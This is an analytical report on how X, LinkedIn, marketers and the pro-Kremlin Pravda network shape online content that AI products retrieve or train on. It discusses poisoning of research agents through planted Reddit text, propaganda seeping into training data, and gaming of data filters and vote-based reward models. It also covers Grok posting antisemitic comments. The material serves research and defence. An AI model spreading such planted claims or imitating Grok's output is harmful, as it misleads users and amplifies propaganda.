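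Woahn expects payment for AI answers to work like the market for academic journals, where demand recurs and publishers can measure use. If AI companies paid journals by use, the payments might reward a different kind of paper than article fees do. For example, an AI product might answer a doctor's question about a drug by drawing on one review article instead of the forty trials it summarizes. The publisher would then have a reason to commission more reviews, while the answer would generate no payment for the trials.

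## X and LinkedIn: platforms whose owners train the models

An AI developer that owns a platform can train on the platform's content without buying a license. The social network X belongs to the same company as xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. The professional network LinkedIn belongs to Microsoft and trains its own models on what members write. The owner still has to weigh better training data against any loss of readers.

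Owning both the platform and the model could make the incentive stronger. A platform that licenses its data receives only the fee, while a company that owns both keeps everything the data is worth to its model. It can also test the model, see what it does badly and ask users for that content, whereas Reddit or a newspaper has to guess. It sets the platform's rules and doesn't have to worry about a license being renewed.

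xAI's capital spending in 2025 was $12.7 billion, according to Digital Applied (2026), while X sold $1.8 billion of advertising, according to Social Media Today. If better posts saved xAI just 1% of that spending, or $127 million, the saving would make up for losing 7% of X's advertising. By comparison, a rule that raised Reddit's licensing income by a fifth would have made up for losing only about 1.1% of its advertising in late 2026. Nobody has shown that better posts would save xAI close to 1%, but an owner that spends this much on AI could accept a larger loss of readers than a licensor could.

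But a platform's owner can also get training data elsewhere. In April 2026, xAI's parent company, SpaceX, signed an agreement with Cursor, which makes a coding tool, and took an option to buy the company for $60 billion. SpaceX says in its prospectus that it expects Cursor's records of how programmers work to improve Grok's training. Such records would have been hard to produce on X, whatever the platform's rules.

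### X closes its data to other developers

xAI bought X in March 2025, in a deal that valued the network at $33 billion after debt. Elon Musk, who controlled both companies, said they would "combine the data, models, compute, distribution and talent", Fortune (2025) reported. SpaceX, which Musk also runs, bought xAI in February 2026. Its prospectus calls X a "data engine" for its AI business and counts about 350 million posts a day. Grok uses X's posts both in training and when it answers questions.

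X had allowed AI training on its public posts under a 2023 change to its privacy policy, and later loosened its rules for third parties, according to iAfrica. On June 4, 2025, about ten weeks after the merger, it barred outside developers from using its content to train large models. *X ban using its content or API to fine-tune or train* (Vidonne, 2025) suggests that X wanted to keep the posts for its own models or sell them to chosen partners. The developer agreement that X updated in October still included the ban (X, 2025). But X's third-party collaborators could still train on its data unless users opted out, according to KnowTechie's *X (Twitter) locks down data, no more free AI training from tweets*.

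X still sells data. *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026) lists $88 million from data licensing in 2025, apparently as a total, while Digital Applied treats it as the increase over 2024. The second reading fits the accounts better, because the $88 million and the figures listed beside it for advertising and AI services add up to almost exactly $580 million, the amount by which xAI's revenue grew. X's total income from data was therefore probably higher than $88 million. Some of that income may come from buyers who analyze posts without training models on them.

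Like Reddit's lawsuits, the ban protects the data without shaping it.

### The request for "divisive facts"

In June 2025, a Grok reply to a user on X stated that the right had committed more political violence than the left since 2016. Gold reported in *Elon Musk isn’t happy with his AI chatbot* that Musk called this "objectively false" and accused Grok of "parroting legacy media", although the reply had cited government data. Within days, Musk announced that xAI would use a new version of Grok to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge", filling gaps and deleting errors, and then retrain Grok on the result.

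On June 21, Musk asked X's users to contribute "divisive facts" to the training. He wanted statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", and apparently offered no payment for them. Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025) reports Holocaust denial and other conspiracy theories among the replies. Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025) lists claims that secondhand smoke isn't real, that Michelle Obama is a man and that COVID-19 vaccines caused millions of unexplained deaths.

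Reporters chose these examples because they were false, so they don't show what share of the replies was false. The request was still a poor way to collect facts, because it drew people who followed Musk closely enough to see it and cared enough to answer, and because Musk asked for claims that others would find offensive. Adobe, which also asked people for specific training material, at least reviewed the clips before paying for them.

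It is unknown whether xAI trained on any of the replies. The company did not immediately respond to Axios's questions about Musk's plans. It released Grok 4 on July 9, 18 days after the request. That left little time for the replies to affect the main part of Grok 4's training, though xAI could have used them in the later stage that adjusts a model's behavior, or in a subsequent model.

On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic comments on X and praised Hitler. Two explanations have been offered, and neither connects the incident to the replies Musk requested in June. xAI blamed Grok's instructions, the text supplied to the model before each reply. According to the company's statement, quoted by Willison (2025), its engineers ran experiments to isolate the lines responsible. These included instructions not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct and to reflect the tone of the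 post being answered. Such instructions don't alter a model's weights, so if xAI is right, Grok could have behaved this way even if nobody had replied to Musk. Experts told Czopek that the training material probably contributed too, since Grok had learned partly from X posts. Both explanations could be true, because a model can imitate an ugly tone more easily if its training data contains many examples.

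Musk disliked one of Grok's answers about politics and, within days, asked X's users to write material that would change how Grok answered. The request shows how directly an owner can act, but it wasn't content shaping, because X's rules and rewards stayed the same.

### X changes what it pays creators for

X has shared revenue with popular users since July 2023. *X creates a new revenue model for creators* (Mercante, 2026) reports that, to qualify, users needed a premium subscription, 500 verified followers and 5 million views in three months, and that they could earn money by recycling other people's posts or provoking arguments. In April 2026, X tested sending part of the money to a post's original author. In July, its head of product, Nikita Bier, said that users who repeatedly begged for replies or follows would lose their payments, and that Grok had become better at catching them, according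 to Social Media Today.

On September 8, X began replacing the whole scheme with its *Original Content Rewards Program*, which pays nothing for posts that copy other people's work, change it only slightly or mainly compile it. The program also excludes misleading posts and anything "created or posted using automated means". A developer training on X would welcome all these rules. Social Media Today speculated that cleaner training data might be reason enough for the change, but said it wasn't clear whether X wanted better data or more engaged users.

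X's executives gave other reasons. Allegra Jacchia, who leads X's creator products, told Mercante that the goal was to reward new ideas and "quality over quantity". When X tested the April change, Bier said he wanted content that brings new value to the timeline, according to MediaPost's *X Prioritizes Original Content By Cutting Aggregator Payouts*.

X also seems to have designed the payment rule for readers. Creators earn money when premium subscribers see their posts in the home feed, and fewer than 1% of X's users subscribe. Views of replies don't count toward the 500,000 views a creator needs to join. A developer teaching a model conversation would presumably reward good replies, whether or not their readers subscribed. It could also remove copied posts from its training set without changing anyone's pay, whereas readers have to scroll past them. And X hasn't clearly said whether AI-generated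 pictures count as automated, which a developer worried about training on other models' output would want to settle.

Musk's control of X doesn't always lead to cleaner data either. In March 2026, X proposed to stop rewarding people for posting about other countries' politics. Social Media Today reports that Musk abandoned the plan after complaints from some of his favorite users.

In September, X offered rewards to creators who suggested uses for Grok Bot, its new AI assistant, according to MediaPost's *X Incentivizes Creators To Share Use Cases For Grok AI Assistant* (2026). The offer could produce useful data, but it looks more like a way to promote the assistant.

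### LinkedIn's collaborative articles

LinkedIn introduced collaborative articles in March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. It used AI, with some help from its editors, to write questions about work, such as how to qualify as a sound designer. It then invited members to answer, choosing them by their experience, skills and past activity on the site. Unlike Quora, which had paid people for questions, LinkedIn could generate as many as it liked and needed people only for the answers.

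LinkedIn rewarded frequent contributors with a gold "Community Top Voice" badge, which appeared beside their names with a subject such as sales or copywriting. The badge expired after 60 days, so members had to keep contributing to keep it. (LinkedIn's editors award a separate blue badge by invitation.) The articles passed a million contributions in 2023, according to Social Media Today, and 10 million by March 2024, according to Goldman (2024), in *‘Cesspool of AI crap’ or smash hit?*.

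Social Media Today considered the badge the main attraction. It costs LinkedIn almost nothing to produce, so it is good value if it brings in millions of answers. But LinkedIn was also improving its invitations and displaying contributors more prominently during the same months, so the counts don't show how many answers the badge produced.

They also don't show how many answers people wrote themselves. LinkedIn had no rule against AI-written contributions. Joe Apfelbaum, who runs a marketing agency, told Goldman that he earned a badge only after he began using EvyAI, an assistant he had created for writing and editing these answers. He said it had 8,000 users in 35 countries. Several members thought many answers read like AI output, but nobody measured how many were.

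The checks on quality were weak in other ways. LinkedIn asked Cassie Evans, a developer, about current trends in ActionScript, a programming language for Flash, which was discontinued in 2020. Nikki Pilkington, a search consultant, received a Top Copywriting Voice badge even though she had answered a question about burnout by blaming LinkedIn's "awful AI-written articles".

### Was LinkedIn collecting training data?

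Through the articles, LinkedIn collected professional advice sorted by subject and linked to each contributor's name and career history. Such material would be useful to an AI developer, and Microsoft was then OpenAI's largest partner and investor, so it was easy to suspect that LinkedIn had created the format to get training data.

LinkedIn told Goldman that training was "not the primary goal of the feature". It said members had asked for a place to share advice about everyday problems at work, and that it didn't "directly share" the contributions with others to train their models. It acknowledged using them to train its own models, including those for its feed, job recommendations and search. The words "primary" and "directly" don't rule out training as a secondary goal or indirect sharing, but spokespeople often speak this carefully, and the wording isn't evidence of either.

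Attracting readers is a good enough reason for the project. In 2023 LinkedIn described the articles as its fastest-growing source of traffic, and their weekly readership more than tripled between September of that year and March 2024. Any site that sells advertising and subscriptions would want that growth, whether or not it trained models.

As Goldman pointed out, neither LinkedIn's user agreement nor its privacy policy specifically mentioned AI or model training in April 2024. That September, LinkedIn disclosed a default-on setting that let it use members' data to train generative models, and it updated its terms in November. It initially excluded members in the European Union and the United Kingdom, then extended the practice to them in November 2025, with a way to opt out. These terms cover posts and profiles generally, so LinkedIn didn't need a special format to get text for training.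 But they can't show what LinkedIn intended in March 2023.

LinkedIn stopped awarding the gold badge on October 8, 2024, and the last ones were due to disappear by December 7. According to Social Media Today, LinkedIn said it couldn't maintain high standards for a badge that members received automatically. It could have ended the badge for readers' sake, to stop presenting the wrong people as experts. It could also have wanted better training data, since answers generated to win a badge would be of little use, and its own models might have learned to treat users of AI writing tools as authorities.

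Social Media Today predicted that the format would soon fade, while LinkedIn was still urging members to contribute as a way to show their expertise and meet people. Later accounts conflict about what happened to the format. Comparing weekly contribution counts from before and after October 8 would show how much the badge had mattered.

### Purpose and use

| | Musk's request, 2025 | X's new creator pay, 2026 | LinkedIn's articles, 2023–24 |
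|---|---|---|---|
| What the platform asked for | "Divisive facts" | Original posts | Answers to AI-written questions |
| Reward | Apparently only attention | Money for views by subscribers | A 60-day badge |
| Stated purpose | Training Grok | Attracting creators and improving the feed | Sharing professional advice |
| Use in training | Unknown for these replies | Grok trains on X posts generally | LinkedIn acknowledges training its own models |

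Musk said the replies were for training, but there is no evidence that xAI used them. LinkedIn acknowledged the training use but denied that training was the main purpose. X has changed its user incentives and trains on the posts, but hasn't publicly connected the two. None of these cases is as well documented as Shutterstock's.

When the same company owns the platform and trains the models, its motive is harder to establish because it has no licensing contract to disclose or separate revenue to report. At LinkedIn, the best evidence would be records of how staff and software chose the questions. The suspicion that LinkedIn was shaping content for AI training would be largely right if the people building its models had requested subjects that those models handled badly. If LinkedIn chose questions that many people were typing into search engines, it was doing much the same as Quora.

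## Marketers and propagandists who write for AI models without a license

Marketers and propagandists write for AI models because a mention in a chatbot's answer can sell a product or spread a claim. No AI developer pays them, and unlike the owners of X and LinkedIn, they usually control neither the platform nor the model. Some of the content that AI products draw on would therefore have changed even if no developer had bought a license.

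### Generative engine optimization

Generative engine optimization (GEO), which marketers also call answer engine optimization (AEO), is the practice of writing or changing content so that AI answers cite it, mention it or rely on it more. It grew out of the search optimization that content farms practiced, but a page now has to get through more steps. The AI product has to run a search, find the page, rank it high enough to read and then use it in the answer. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and concluded that the evidence for GEO is strong only for pages the AI product has already found.

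Marketers often claim that GEO raises visibility by "up to 40%". Martinez traces the figure to the 2023 paper that introduced the term, in which Aggarwal and colleagues gave a model five web pages for each question and rewrote one of them. Adding quotations raised that page's share of the answer, weighted toward earlier passages, from 19.3% to 27.2%, a relative gain of 41%. But the model was always given the page, and the five shares always added up to 100%, so the other pages lost what this one gained.

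Later tests found much smaller gains. In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) rewrote pages for more than 1,900 queries in six areas, including retail, news and debates, and measured whether the model then cited them earlier. Only 3 of 54 combinations of method and area brought a statistically significant improvement with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and none did with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. For retail products, the best method moved a page up by an average of 0.36 places, while placing the unchanged page first among those given to the model moved it up by 2.77. The gains also shrank toward zero as more sellers adopted the same method.

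Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, collected 158,099 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity over 90 days, most of them about home internet service and the rest about business software. In the home internet data, pages with a block of frequently asked questions, a common GEO recommendation, had 18.1% more citations than other pages. But popular websites use these blocks more often. Among pages of the same website, those with a block had 3.4% fewer citations, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Pages had 14.1% more citations for each standard deviation increase in how closely their titles matched people's questions.

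Even so, the page features together explained only 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations among pages of the same website. How often ChatGPT's own search retrieved a page and how high it ranked the page explained 32%. These are associations, and Chen and Koudas used small models and questions written for clients of their monitoring platform. Their result still fits the experiments, since both suggest that writers have limited influence over whether AI products cite them.

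A citation doesn't necessarily bring visitors. In *Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth*, Watanabe and Nakayashiki (2026) report on their company, Glasp, which rewrote its question-and-answer pages about YouTube videos. Visits from ChatGPT to those pages rose 6.1-fold between January and May 2026, but visits to the rest of the site, which wasn't rewritten, rose 3.5-fold because ChatGPT itself was growing. After allowing for earlier trends, they estimate that the changes multiplied visits by 1.82. Jumps almost that large had appeared by chance in the earlier data, so they call the result suggestive.

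Glasp also looked at which nonexistent pages AI crawlers had tried to fetch and created pages to match the most frequent requests. Demand Media had similarly used search terms to decide what to publish. A website's operators can see what AI products request in their own server logs, without a license or a report from the buyer.

### Who pays for GEO

The weak evidence has not deterred investors. Profound, an AI marketing company, was valued at more than $1 billion after a funding round in February 2026, according to The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026). Other firms sell mentions directly. EMARKETER's *Are marketers seeking AI citations ruining Reddit?* reports that Just Reddit Agency charges from $2,500 a month for 35 to 100 mentions of a brand. If the lowest price buys 35 mentions, each costs about $71. Contributors earn nothing from Reddit's licenses,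 so marketing gives people a much stronger financial reason to write for AI models.

Some publishers now sell GEO to advertisers. Digiday's *Publishers debate the value of AI licensing and GEO* reports that TIME analyzes how AI search engines describe a brand, compares this with how the brand wants to be described, and sells it TIME-branded content to improve the message. An unnamed executive at an industry event suggested that publishers could also rework existing articles to help a partner brand appear in AI answers, then write new ones around them.

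If an advertiser paid a publisher to alter its articles, that would be a larger change than news licenses are known to have caused. An AI developer with a license to the publisher's work might then also be paying for the altered articles. Some executives doubted that generative engine optimization (GEO) was worth the effort for publishers themselves, because appearing in AI answers brings them so few readers. Advertisers may not mind, since a favorable answer can help them even if nobody clicks on the source.

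### Covert promotion on Reddit

AI developers value Reddit because its users seem to say what they think and have nothing to sell. Marketers want their recommendations to appear there for the same reason. As AI products rely more on a forum, planted comments become more valuable, and they make the forum less reliable.

Licensing can strengthen this incentive by giving AI products quick access to new posts. Axios' *Brands turn to Reddit as AI makes it impossible to ignore* (2025) linked Reddit's deals with OpenAI and Google to brands opening accounts on the site, many under their own names. But the incentive can exist without a license. The Verge's *Can Reddit fend off a new wave of AI SEO spam?* reported that Reddit was the most-cited site in May 2026 across a group of AI products that included Perplexity, which Reddit had sued to protect its data.

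The Verge describes an account in r/SkincareAddiction, a community with more than a million weekly visitors, that repeatedly praised one company's skin spray across threads. Nobody established who ran it. The moderators took action against the account and now hold posts about the brand for review. In r/loseit, a weight-loss community, moderators automatically filter a list of brands they suspect of secret advertising. The moderators of r/indieheads, a music community, instead let record labels take part if they identify themselves, and dozens have signed up. It isn't clear whether those labels were trying to reach AI models or just music fans.

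The motive is more explicit in r/biohackers, whose members discuss supplements and experimental drugs. In June 2026, its moderators banned new standalone posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. They moved those discussions into weekly threads, according to Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search* (2026). The moderators said that "companies are using us for AEO" (answer engine optimization), according to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*. They also blamed growing interest in peptides and a flood of AI-written material.

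In this case AI did change a forum's moderation, though the moderators receive none of the license fees. Someone who knew only that Reddit had sold its data and that r/biohackers then tightened its rules could easily mistake this for content shaping. The new rule also restricts people with honest questions about peptides. Maya Adivi, who moderates r/SkincareAddiction, told The Verge that she has become more suspicious of small brands, though she would like to see more of them.

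Reddit announced in July 2026 that its improved systems had caught 25,000 spammy posts and comments a day in the first quarter. Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* adds that the systems canceled nearly two million inauthentic votes a day, which matters to any developer that uses votes as labels. Reddit also said that users were seeing 20% less spam, though The Star compares this with the year before and Engadget with the previous three months. Reddit attributed the rise in detected spam to better detection, so the count doesn't show that spam was increasing. It also doesn't show how much of the spam was meant for AI models. Volunteers made more than 52% of removals in the second half of 2025.

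Reddit may remove a promotional post only after an AI product has used it. Shanzila Ahmed, whose company ReachLLM promotes brands on Reddit, told Bloomberg that ChatGPT had cited some of the company's posts within a day, and that Reddit had since taken some of those posts down. An AI product that searches Reddit should eventually stop finding a removed post, but a copy may remain in a training set.

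An experiment at Cornell suggests that AI products have little protection against planted promotional text. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Triedman, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2026) examines three AI systems that search the web and write reports. Sites with user-generated content supplied 17% to 23% of the pages these systems retrieved, and Reddit supplied more than half of those. In a simulation, adding a small amount of promotional text to a retrieved thread often got a product into the answer, as 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* reports. The researchers altered copies of the threads rather than posting on Reddit, so they didn't test whether moderators would have removed the text first.

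Marketers' rewards also depend on decisions that neither they nor Reddit control. Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations fell from 3.83% to 0.52% in August 2026, according to Promptwatch figures in Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026). Promptwatch suspects a change in how ChatGPT selects sources but can't rule out a fault in its own data. If the drop was real, researchers could check whether covert promotion on Reddit declined afterwards. A decline would be good evidence that marketers had been writing for ChatGPT and not just for human readers.

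### The Pravda network

Propagandists can have even less reason than marketers to care about human readers when their sites have almost none to lose by writing for AI models. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The sites only republish material from Russian state media, officials and sympathetic influencers. The Decoder reported that one of them had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

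The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned in February 2025 that the Pravda network seemed to be aimed at chatbots, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". In March, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published an audit that tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods in 33.55% of their answers, debunked them in 48.22% and gave no real answer in the rest, according to Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*.

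An academic study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disputed the audit. It asked four chatbots 13 questions in April 2025, repeating each one in Britain and Switzerland, and reviewed all 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, usually with some caution. The study also criticized NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting some claims that chatbots had flagged as disinformation.

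The researchers also proposed that "data voids" could explain the citations. A data void is a subject on which reliable sources have published little, so a search finds mostly unreliable ones. All 34 citations came in answers to ten narrowly worded questions, five of them taken from NewsGuard. The three questions about widely debunked claims produced none. The researchers argued that successful grooming should have affected answers to broad questions too.

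This is good evidence that the network had not overwhelmed chatbots on well-covered subjects. It is much weaker evidence against deliberate manipulation, because a propagandist can create the void by inventing a story that no reliable outlet has covered. The researchers acknowledge that people can create voids artificially, and Lawfare attributes some failures to deliberate grooming and others to falsehoods that spread through search results. The two explanations are compatible, since a void makes a chatbot vulnerable and someone can exploit it on purpose.

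Newer tests have found higher rates than the academic study did. The British research group Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian front organization under EU sanctions. About one in six answers supported or amplified the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their origin, and 52% rebutted them, according to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026). For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index deliberately chose subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims in about seven out of ten answers.

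| Test | Subject of the questions | Chatbots or models | Answers that repeated or supported the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false stories from the Pravda network | 10 | 33.55% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | 10 narrow claims and 3 widely debunked ones | 4 | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims by one Russian front organization | 5 | About one in six |
| GDI, October 2026 | Subjects with little or no mainstream coverage | 2 | 70% and 71% |

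These figures don't show that the problem grew between 2025 and 2026, because each group chose different questions and counted answers differently. The highest rate comes from the test limited to data voids, which is consistent with the academic study's findings. All four tests began with claims the researchers already knew propagandists were spreading, so none measures how often ordinary users receive propaganda.

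Reporters Without Borders tested whether chatbots give users access to Russian state outlets that the EU has sanctioned. Most did, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). That may undermine the sanctions, but a chatbot can link to RT, one of those outlets, without endorsing what it published.

### Retrieval or training?

News reports often describe the Pravda network as corrupting training data. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) makes this claim in its title, but the NewsGuard statement it quotes refers to chatbots' "retrieved data". The difference matters because a developer can block a site from its chatbot's search results, but blocking it won't undo what a model has already learned in training.

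When a chatbot cites a Pravda page, as in the 34 answers above, it almost certainly retrieved that page. When it repeats a claim without citing a source, the answer alone doesn't show where the claim came from. The same uncertainty applies to marketing. Chen and Koudas found that 46% of ChatGPT's mentions of brands the user hadn't named had no support in any page it cited, and they attribute such mentions to information already in the model. They didn't test whether marketing had put that information there.

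DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) offers some direct evidence that propaganda gets into training. It reports that an audit found material from the Pravda network in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. Researchers also got a major open-weights model to reproduce some of this material almost word for word, so at least one model had learned some of it. Other experiments suggest that a few hundred documents can sometimes change a model's behavior. But to show that the propaganda had worked, researchers would need to find a model offering its claims in answer to ordinary questions about Ukraine, not just reciting an article when prompted.

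Developers can remove known propaganda before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers excluded the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions. They believed they were the first to filter training data this way. Such a filter needs constant updating because the network keeps adding new domains. It also can't catch everything that has spread to more respectable sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found links to the network among Wikipedia's sources and in the notes that X's users write to correct misleading posts.

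## How platform content becomes data about values and preferences

Most people who post on forums are not trying to influence an AI model. Suppose someone on r/AskHR, a Reddit community about problems at work, writes that a colleague is padding expense claims and asks whether to report it. One commenter advises telling a manager and keeping records, while another says to stay out of it.

A developer could include the thread in ordinary training text, from which a model learns to predict the next word. It could use the votes on the two replies as preference data and train a model to favor answers like the one with more votes. It could also train a model to imitate that reply as an example of good advice on a moral question. A platform's rules can affect each of these uses in a different way.

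### How a quality filter chooses text

Developers collect far more web text than they want, so they score each document with a quality filter and train mostly on those that score well. Many filters are trained on examples of good text. *DataComp-LM* (DCLM, 2024) describes a filter trained on 200,000 good examples and 200,000 random web pages. Half of the good examples were AI-written instructions and answers from OpenHermes 2.5. The other half were questions from r/explainlikeimfive, a Reddit community where people ask for simple explanations, each paired with its top-voted answer.

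The filter scores a document by the words it contains, not by whether its claims are true. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) lists the words that raise a document's score the most. They include "Why", "Answer:", "Additionally", "ELI5" (the Reddit community's abbreviation) and "Edit:", which Reddit users write when they add something to a post. So Reddit's voters, along with the writing patterns of an AI model, helped determine which pages developers kept from unrelated websites.

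News articles scored poorly. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) found that many documents with scores near zero were well written and informative. It suggested that the filter had learned to treat the format of a news article as a sign of low quality, which a newspaper could not fix by improving its reporting.

Other developers reused this approach. *GneissWeb* (2025) applied the same classifier alongside one of its own. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a filter trained on the same two sources plus two collections of chatbot conversations. But the r/explainlikeimfive sample it cites dates from 2019, so Reddit's later changes could not have affected the sample.

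FineWeb-Edu, a dataset released in 2024, replaced the voters with an AI model. The model scored a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a small, fast classifier learned to predict those scores for the remaining pages. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) adopted this approach for Turkish because simple rules don't catch gambling pages, advertising and search-engine bait when the grammar is good.

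The AI company Reflection used a newer method, which it describes in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It divided 97 billion documents into mathematics, code, science and engineering, other English text, and other languages, so that a page of mathematics would not have to resemble a forum answer. An AI judge then scored a random sample of thousands of documents in each group from 0 to 4, and the developers used those scores to compare possible filters:

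efficiency = (average score of the text kept − average score of all the text) / share of the text removed

If the average score is 2.0, a filter that removes 20% of the text and raises the average to 2.2 has an efficiency of 1, while one that removes 5% and raises it to 2.1 has an efficiency of 2. Removing text at random has an expected efficiency of zero. Reflection calculated that a set of older, widely used rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the text in its technical web collections, so one developer may discard pages that another would rank among its best.

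### Writing for the filter

Website owners could learn to write pages that score well on a filter like DCLM's. The Olmo 3 team published its classifier, so anyone can score a page, rewrite it as questions and answers, and score it again. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) examined this weakness by using software to restyle existing web pages, though it describes its figures as only approximate measures of the problem's size.

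The gain from a higher score could be large. Olmo 3's developers sorted the web pages on each topic into 20 tiers by score. In one example, they discard the lowest 40% and include the top 5% seven times each. A page that rose from the 30th percentile to the 97th would go from no copies in the training set to seven.

Companies that license their data have less reason to shape content to pass a developer's filters. A developer that has paid for a collection has already chosen it and may not filter it as it would other data. Even a seller paid by volume would gain only if the buyer measured volume after filtering, and the seller would also need to know which filter the buyer used.

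Marketers and propagandists have a better reason than platforms to write text that passes training-data filters, because they want their text in the training set whether or not anyone pays for it. Some marketers may already be doing this by accident, because the FAQs they add to attract citations are the kind of text a DCLM-style filter tends to score highly.

### How votes become preference data

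Developers often use preference data to train a reward model, a program that scores answers, and then train the chatbot to give answers that score well. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), an early Anthropic paper, describes how researchers got such data from Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow. They scored each answer as log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, and added a point if the person who asked had accepted it. An answer with 14 upvotes scored 4 and one with 30 scored 5, so the asker's acceptance counted about as much as doubling the upvotes.

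The reward model learns from pairs of answers. It gives each answer a number, r, and the standard formula turns the two numbers into a probability that people prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose the voters on r/AskHR preferred "tell a manager" (A) to "stay out of it" (B), but the reward model initially scores A at 0.2 and B at 0.8. The formula gives A a 35% chance of winning. Training changes the model's weights to make the voters' actual choice more likely. If the scores move to 1.5 for A and 0.3 for B, A's chance rises to 77%. After training on many thousands of pairs, the model can score replies that nobody has voted on.

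Votes are an imperfect way to compare replies, because early replies are visible for longer and can collect more votes. The *Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP)*, which contains 385,000 pairs from 18 Reddit communities, including r/AskHR, therefore uses a pair only if the later reply has the higher score. For example, if "stay out of it" appeared at 9:00 and has 40 points, while "tell a manager" appeared at 11:00 and has 65, SHP treats "tell a manager" as the preferred reply. If the times were reversed, SHP would leave the pair out. *StackExchange Paired*, a collection of more than 10 million pairs, takes up to ten pairs from each question and treats the higher-rated answer as the better one.

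### Why the better answer doesn't always win

In August 2009, Stack Exchange began listing answers with equal scores in random order instead of chronological order. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) used this change as a natural experiment and found that users were up to 30% more likely to choose an older answer when it came first. An earlier study of the same change had found no significant effect, apparently because it pooled all the questions together. *The Myopia of Crowds* (2016) found that people relied more on the order of the page as answers accumulated, and were more likely to vote for an answer once the asker had accepted it.

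Early votes on a post influence later ones. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015) found that giving Reddit posts a single random upvote raised their final scores on average, and a single random downvote lowered them. It also estimated that only 0.25% of Reddit's daily visitors voted on what they saw. A few fake accounts voting early could therefore have a disproportionate effect on which reply a reward model learns to favor.

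A change in ranking can alter what votes mean even if nobody writes or votes differently. SHP's rule assumes that the earlier reply had the advantage in visibility. If Reddit began to show new replies first, or brought old threads back into people's feeds, a later reply could win because more people saw it. A developer that kept using the same rule would mistake the more visible reply for the better one. Reddit could well bring back old threads, since its chief executive has complained that the home feed can recommend only posts from the past week.

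Removing content also affects the preference data, because nobody can vote for a reply that a moderator has deleted. SHP leaves out comments by people who have closed their accounts, too. If a licensing deal led some users to leave, as Unsplash's dataset did with a few of its photographers, a new dataset collected under the same rules would omit everything they had written.

Moderators' decisions can become training labels. For *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), Spangher, Huang and colleagues assembled 317 million human judgments on 2.8 million texts, including votes, accepted answers and moderators' removals of posts in Reddit communities for jokes and fiction. A model trained on the removals learns to predict what moderators will reject, so if a community changed its rules to please companies buying data for AI training, the labels would change too.

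A change in voters' standards might be difficult to notice, because a developer can't easily check for one if nobody can fully describe the original standards. Spangher and colleagues compared models that learned directly from the texts and judgments with models that could use only criteria written in words or computer code. The criteria always failed to explain some of the preferences that the first models could predict, and they left the most unexplained for community votes.

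### What developers have disclosed since 2025

The most detailed recent account is *WorldPM* (2025), by Wang, Lin and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team. They trained a separate reward model on 800,000 preference pairs from each of three forums, then tested the models on judgments from other sources.

| Source of the votes | Agreement with people choosing between chatbot answers | RewardBench (chat, reasoning and safety) | RM-Bench (chat, code, math and safety) |
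|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 60.2% | 69.0% | 60.9% |
| Reddit | 55.1% | 77.0% | 60.7% |
| Stack Exchange | 62.8% | 84.4% | 72.5% |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics only | 62.9% | 83.3% | 75.0% |

Reddit's votes were only slightly better than a coin toss at predicting which chatbot answer people would choose, which suggests that the votes are a poor guide to what chatbot users want. The text of Reddit's posts may still help teach models how to talk, as its chief executive has said.

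The last row matters more for content shaping. A model trained on votes on mathematics answers learned nearly as much about general preferences as one trained on votes from the whole network. A change in how people vote on one specialized board could therefore affect how a model judges answers on other subjects.

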